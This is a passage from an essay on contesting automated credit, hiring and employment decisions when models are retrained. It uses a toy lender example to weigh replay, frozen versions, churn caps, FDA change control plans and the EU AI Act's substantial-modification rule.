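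A scarce benefit causes a different problem. If a company wrongly ranked an applicant below the person it hired, it can't give her the job without dismissing somebody who did nothing wrong and may have left another job to take it. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must at least consider how far people have relied on the old one, as DACA recipients had when they started degrees and bought homes. By analogy, the reviewer should consider the person who was hired, and compensation or the next vacancy is usually a better remedy. The size of the loss may also be unclear. If a faulty version ranked four people below the one who got the job, only one of the four would have been hired without the fault.

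These cases suggest that the reviewer should decide separately whether the refusal was a mistake and what to do about it now. To decide whether it was a mistake, the reviewer should apply the version of the rule in force at the time, with any unlawful part removed. If it was, the usual remedy is to give the person what they would have received. The lender can ask for a different remedy if it has evidence that a loan would now harm the person, or if someone else has the only place. A higher cut-off alone does not justify a different remedy, so the applicant in the toy example should get her loan.

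The lender could also decide in advance which version applies. Wachter and colleagues mention models "artificially frozen" for one person, so that she faces the same version next time, and contracts in which the organisation promises a particular result if she makes a stated change within a set period. They propose these for people who want to change a future decision, like the second applicant. A similar promise would work for contests if the refusal letter said that the lender would correct any wrong data and reconsider the application under the cut-off of 575.

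### Whether a correction reaches anyone else

Other people besides the applicant may have a stranger's debt on their files. The GDPR lets her have her own data corrected, and a controller that corrects the data must normally tell everyone it disclosed the data to. If a credit bureau supplied the wrong debt, the other lenders that received it should learn of the correction. But this duty covers only her data, and it doesn't expressly require those lenders to reconsider their decisions about her.

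Even correcting one file can affect other people. The toy lender sets each cut-off at the previous month's average score. If 1,000 people applied in month three, adding 20 points to one score raises the average by 0.02, so the month-four cut-off should have been 587.52 instead of 587.5. That difference will rarely matter. But if 100 of the 1,000 had the same error, the cut-off should have been 589.5, and the lender accepted some people in month four whom it should have refused. Taking their loans away would be hard to justify, since the borrowers have relied on them.

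A Texas court heard a case involving a version of this problem. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary system from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as a ground for dismissal. When teachers asked why it couldn't recalculate an incorrect score, the district said it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports.

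In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), one teacher's score could be accurate only if everyone's data were accurate, which the court called a "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher therefore couldn't check her own score without access to the other teachers' data. Small changes also mattered, because scores of −1.99 and −2.01 led to different ratings. The court followed *Banks* and held that teachers facing dismissal needed a chance to test their scores. The case continued even though the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, because the district was still considering similar systems.

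The court wrote that if a public agency makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't properly challenge, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". It didn't order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The ruling only allowed this part of the teachers' case to go on, and the parties then settled. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reprinted the union's announcement of the terms. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. This protected all the district's teachers, including the seven who had sued, but didn't itself correct any past scores.

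How far a correction should reach depends on where the error was. If it was only in the applicant's file, correcting the file and deciding again is enough. If the bureau confuses people who share a name, it should look for others with the same problem. An error in the lender's code, such as counting every debt twice, affects everyone judged by that version. The lender can use version identifiers to find them and rerun their cases with the repaired code. Most won't know anything went wrong, so a remedy that depends on complaints will miss them.

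The EU has gone further for platform workers than for borrowers. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a platform whose decision has infringed a worker's rights must rectify it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing or abandoning the automated system. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no comparable duty to repair the system. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that a platform must answer a worker's challenge in writing within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

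A lender that retrains would also have to correct its training data. If strangers' debts are scattered at random across the files of people who repaid, the model learns to give debts too little weight. Correcting one file among thousands will hardly change that, but correcting all of them should make the next version count debts more heavily. The second applicant, whose debt is real, may then score less than 560.

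## What stability a right to contest requires

Putting old decisions right would be simpler if lenders changed their rules less often. A reviewer would have only one cut-off to apply, and an applicant could check her refusal against the rule the lender still uses. This suggests an argument that a right to contest requires a stable rule:

1. To contest a decision, a person must be able to test the rule that made it.
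2. Nobody can test a rule that has since changed.
3. So the rule must stay the same for as long as people can contest its decisions.

If the argument is right, a lender that retrains its model every month can't offer a real right to contest, and online learning is ruled out for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits.

But the second premise is false wherever replay works. The toy lender can keep its old cut-off while applying a new one to new applicants. In month five, a reviewer can still replay the first applicant's refusal with the stranger's debt removed, and the test works as well as it would have in month three.

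Nobody can run this test if the lender has deleted the old version. Keeping a copy would fix this without requiring the lender to stop updating. Even if the rule never changed, the lender could still make the test impossible by overwriting the applicant's inputs.

The first premise is also too strong. Someone accused of illegally renting out her flat can prove that she never rented it out, without testing any rule.

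An applicant can't use a copy of the old rule to find out whether today's advice will work in two months, or to make the lender offer a loan on the old terms. Applicants who want those things need other guarantees, but none of these guarantees requires a rule that never changes.

### Why performative stability is the wrong requirement

Research on retraining precisely defines a kind of stability that a right to contest might seem to need. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. For the toy lender, the stable cut-off is 600.

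The first applicant doesn't need the lender's cut-off to have stabilised. The lender replaced the month-three cut-off of 575 a month later, but she can still prove from the record that the refusal was a mistake.

A stable cut-off would not have protected her either. Suppose someone applies after the cut-off has settled at 600. Her score should be 610, but a stranger's debt on her file lowers it to 590, so the lender refuses her. The lender recalculates its cut-off every month, gets 600 each time, and refuses her whenever she reapplies. A stable model fits the population as a whole but can still be wrong about her. If the lender hasn't kept her inputs, she can't show why it refused her.

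### Six possible guarantees

An organisation could promise several things that are weaker than a permanent rule:

| Guarantee | What the organisation promises | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replay throughout the contest window | It can rerun any decision until the last day on which someone may challenge it | People who claim that their file was wrong, that the organisation misapplied its rule, or that the rule was unlawful |
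| A frozen version while a case is open | It will decide the case under the version that first judged the person | People who have shown a mistake and want a new decision |
| A cap on churn | Each new version will change the results of at most, say, 2 per cent of people | People near the cut-off, who might otherwise lose out by chance |
| Advice honoured for a fixed period | It will accept anyone who makes the recommended change in time | People seeking recourse |
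| A minimum life for each version | It will keep each version in force for, say, six months | People who suspect discrimination against a group |
| Limits on change set in advance | It will change only certain parts of the rule, within stated bounds and after stated tests | People judged by a version that broke the limits |

Replaying a decision requires storage and reduces privacy somewhat, since the organisation has to keep everyone's inputs in case one person complains. The easiest way to evade the guarantee is to shorten the contest window. If people have 30 days to complain, a lender can delete everything on day 31, perhaps before it has sent its reasons. The window should therefore start when the person receives the reasons, and the lender should keep that person's record until the case ends. A lender could also evade the guarantee by keeping its old models but leaving the cut-offs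 out of the record.

The freeze has to be limited to people whose cases are open, because the lender could never update a model that was frozen for everybody. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, 1 per cent of them contest the result and each case takes two months. About 20 cases will then be open at any time, so a general freeze would never end. With the limited freeze, the lender makes a few loans on outdated terms.

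Both sides could abuse it. The lender could close a case quickly and invite the person to apply again under the current version. The second toy applicant, who really owes her debt, could file a hopeless complaint in month three, pay off the debt while it is pending, and then ask the reviewer to compare her new score of 580 with the old cut-off of 575. To prevent this, the reviewer should freeze the facts along with the version. She still owed the money in month three, so her score was 560, which is below the cut-off.

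The cap on churn reduces the number of results that flip by chance, but it also delays corrections, which limits its value to people who contest decisions. If a lender's model wrongly refuses 6 per cent of applicants and the cap is 2 per cent per update, the lender needs at least three updates to correct the error.

A lender can get round the cap by updating often. After twelve monthly updates that each change 2 per cent of results, up to 24 per cent of people could have a different result from their first. The changes may also fall on one group. Among 10,000 applicants, 2 per cent is 200 people, and all of them could belong to a minority of 1,000.

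Hatherley discusses Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The score doesn't penalise corrections. Suppose the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 people, and the new one is right about 880 of those and 30 of the other 100. Accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent and churn is 5 per cent, but compatibility is 97.8 per cent, because only the 20 new mistakes lower the score.

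A minimum compatibility score would therefore be a better promise than a cap on churn, although Hatherley notes that higher compatibility tends to reduce how much an update improves the model. Measuring compatibility also requires knowing the right answers. Hatherley's example is sepsis, for which doctors have no agreed definition or test. Similarly, a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and they are the ones most likely to complain.

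### How long advice lasts

The toy lender's cut-off in month n is 600 − 100/2ⁿ⁻¹. From this the lender could have worked out in month three how long any piece of advice to the second applicant would stay valid. She started at 560:

| Recommended score | Points she has to gain | Last month in which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 575 | 15 | Month 3 |
| 590 | 30 | Month 4 |
| 599 | 39 | Month 7 |
| 600 | 40 | No limit |

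Advice to reach 575 fails at the next reset. A score of 600 would still be enough after every later reset, because the cut-off gets ever closer to 600 without passing it. But paying off her debt gains her only 20 points, half of what she needs to reach 600.

The calculation also assumes that applicants keep responding as before, but the advice could change how they respond. Suppose the lender tells everyone to aim for 600, and from month three this adds 10 points to the average score. The cut-off rises to 597.5 in month four and 608.75 in month five, on its way to 620. People who reached 600 by month five would fail because so many others had followed the same advice. A model that was stable before anyone received advice may become unstable afterwards, which is why König and colleagues ask whether it is stable once people follow the advice.

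A lender that honours its advice doesn't have to predict any of this. It could promise the second applicant that if she pays off the debt within three months, it will apply the cut-off of 575. She would then get her loan in month five with a score of 580, and the lender would be making a loan it would have made two months earlier. The promise would cost the lender more if it had raised the cut-off because of a recession. An employer with one vacancy can't make such a promise to twenty people.

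A lender could keep the promise and make it worthless:

- It could recommend only that people "reduce their debts", which nobody can prove they have done sufficiently.
- It could set the target at 700, so that hardly anyone reaches it.
- It could require everything else on the file to stay the same, although accounts get older every month and most people make some enquiry or other.

The promise should hold unless the person's circumstances have materially worsened. It should cover only changes that make people more likely to repay. Otherwise, the lender will have to reward dummy accounts for as long as the promise lasts.

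If the lender breaks a specific written promise, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision, because the lender has departed from its own rule. Without the promise, she could only apply again.

### How many decisions it takes to find discrimination

Of all the grounds for contest, discriminatory effect seems to need a lasting rule the most, because nobody can see a pattern in one decision. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 40 per cent from group B. An investigator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap where there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

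n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, and 0.45 is the average approval rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, finding a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

If each version lasts a month and judges 50 people from each group, a test of a single version has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the gap. With so few people, the gap would have to be something like 50 against 23 per cent for the test to detect it reliably. Requiring each version to last at least eight months would give the investigator 400 people per group.

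Pooling eight monthly versions gives the same number, but it can mislead. If four of the versions favour group A by ten points and the other four favour group B by ten, the pooled figures show no gap. Pooling can also produce a gap that no version caused:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (approves 60%) | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Version 2 (approves 40%) | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
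| Both together | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

Each version treats the two groups alike. The pooled gap of 12 points appears only because most of group B applied after the lender had become stricter. The investigator can avoid this problem by comparing the groups within each version and then averaging the gaps, which is essentially what the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does. This requires the lender to have recorded which version made each decision. But averaging doesn't help with the versions whose biases cancel out.

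Replay deals with both problems if the lender has kept the inputs. The investigator runs the applications from all eight months through one version, which gives 400 people per group judged by a rule that was in force for only a month. Finding discrimination in the model then no longer requires a minimum life for each version. The sample is imperfect because people who applied in later months were responding to other cut-offs, and some who would have applied under this one may have stayed away. Where loan officers make the final decisions, the investigator has to rely on what they actually decided under each version, because nobody can rerun their judgment.

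Keeping each version in use for longer also helps staff. Hatherley reports research by Bansal and colleagues in which people had learned when to trust a model they worked with, and an update disrupted what they had learned. The joint accuracy of people and model dropped sharply, then recovered as the people adjusted. An employee who reviews refusals may therefore be worst at spotting the model's mistakes just after an update, and replay does not address this.

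A lender could evade a minimum life for each version by running ten versions side by side for the full six months, each on a tenth of the applicants. Setting a minimum number of decisions as well as a minimum time would help. Hatherley also describes copies of one system that diverge because different hospitals update them separately. If a lender's copies diverged in this way, the date of a refusal would no longer identify the version, so the record would also have to include which copy was used.

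### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device regulation already sets limits on change in advance. A manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise certain changes before the manufacturer has developed them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" as part of its application for the device.

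The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed beforehand, and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

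A manufacturer that follows its plan can update the device without seeking authorisation again. It will probably need a new authorisation to make a significant change outside the plan or to release a planned change that failed its test. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also want plans to include ways to detect a failing change and stop or reverse it.

None of this requires the model to stop changing. A plan can include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients. The FDA will also consider devices that learn continuously, though it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates. It recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, which must stay within the device's intended use.

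One provision of section 515C would be useful in lending. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare their device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly different from an older one that had itself drifted. A lender could likewise stop small updates from adding up by measuring churn against a fixed reference version as well as the previous one.

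IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document from an international group of regulators, also suggests that manufacturers compare each changed version with one that has none of the changes and, where possible, describe the combined effect of all the changes.

Limiting only the size of each step would hardly have restrained the toy lender. Suppose its plan allowed the cut-off to rise by at most 25 points a month. The cut-offs would have been 500, 525, 550, 575 and 587.5, which is the original sequence with one step inserted. The first applicant would have received her loan in month three even with the wrong debt, but someone in her position a month later would have been refused. Only a limit on the total rise would stop the drift, and the lender would then have to drop its policy of lending to people who are at least average.

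The FDA's guidance isn't binding, though section 515C is. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports that around 107 devices have been authorised with such plans. IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept the plans yet, and that they make applications longer to prepare and harder to review. A manufacturer will usually need authorisation to revise its plan, too.

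These plans protect patients as a group. An update can pass its test by improving average accuracy and still give one patient a worse result, which the plan gives her no right to challenge. She may benefit indirectly, because the FDA recommends telling users what has changed, for instance through a version history, but the user of many devices is a doctor, not the patient.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

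The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

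Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after launch, and to its performance, aren't substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore plan for retraining and avoid a new assessment each time, much as a manufacturer can under an FDA plan.

The big difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, while providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems generally assess themselves under the AI Act. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. If the toy lender wrote that its cut-off "will follow the average score", the plan would cover every rise to 600, as well as the runaway cut-offs that would result if applicants responded more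 strongly. A range of 500 to 550 would have made the month-three cut-off an unplanned change, though the need for a new assessment would still depend on whether the change affected compliance.

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants and periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. As a side effect, the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another variant, the retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without altering the code or the training data. Schnurr treats both as grey areas, where much depends on what the vendor planned for in its first assessment.

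In a second example, a vendor updates the system a hospital uses to estimate patients' risk before surgery, as the system's change plan allows, and the new scores are more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward's alarm system sets its thresholds from those scores, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system on its own has undergone a substantial modification.

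The same thing could happen between a credit bureau and a bank. If the bureau retrains its model within its plan and scores fall by ten points on average, a bank that leaves its cut-off alone will refuse more people, even though neither company has broken its limits. Someone who contests a refusal would need both companies' records from the same day to find out what happened.

For now, the rule has little practical effect on lending, because the Act's duties for credit scoring don't start until December 2027. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. Even when the rule applies, it leads to a new assessment of the system and doesn't reopen anyone's refusal.

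### When a stable rule does harm

Models that are left unchanged can also treat people unfairly. Hatherley describes a hospital in a poor district that wealthier people move into. Its diagnostic model was trained on the earlier patients and may now misjudge the new ones because they have different illnesses. Similar cases occur in credit. SCHUFA's old score for banks kept giving heavy weight to enquiries while comparison websites were making it normal to shop around.

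A guarantee meant to help people contest decisions could leave more of them worse off. Suppose a version of the lender's model has a fault that wrongly refuses 20 applicants a month. The fault harms 20 people if the lender can replace that version after a month, but 240 if it has to keep each version for a year. If one in twenty of those 240 people contest the refusal and win, 12 get their loans and 228 don't.

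Fixed rules are also easier to game, because people have longer to learn what works. Suppose a trick adds 20 points to an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay, and another 3 per cent of applicants discover it each month. After two months 6 per cent are using it, and after a year 36 per cent are, which raises the average score by about 7 points. Under the toy lender's policy, the next cut-off rises by the same amount for everyone, including applicants who never used the trick.

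Frequent updates can cause harm too, since a new version may bring new faults, and a lender forced to wait might test more carefully. This is a plausible reason to delay a lender that updates every month out of habit, but it doesn't justify keeping a version that the lender knows to be faulty.

These objections count against a minimum life and a cap on churn, which delay changes to the rule for everybody. They are much weaker against replay or a version frozen for one person, because the lender can keep an old rule for old cases and use a better one for new applicants. Of the six guarantees, replay throughout the contest window is the one that most grounds for contest require. A frozen version matters when the person wants a new decision, not just a finding that the old one was wrong.

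A minimum life for each model version can still make sense where staff decide and replay can't reproduce their judgment. The rule would need an exception for urgent faults, and a lender could call every update urgent. To discourage this, the rule could require a lender that replaces a version early because of a fault to rerun the decisions that version made and contact the people it wrongly refused.
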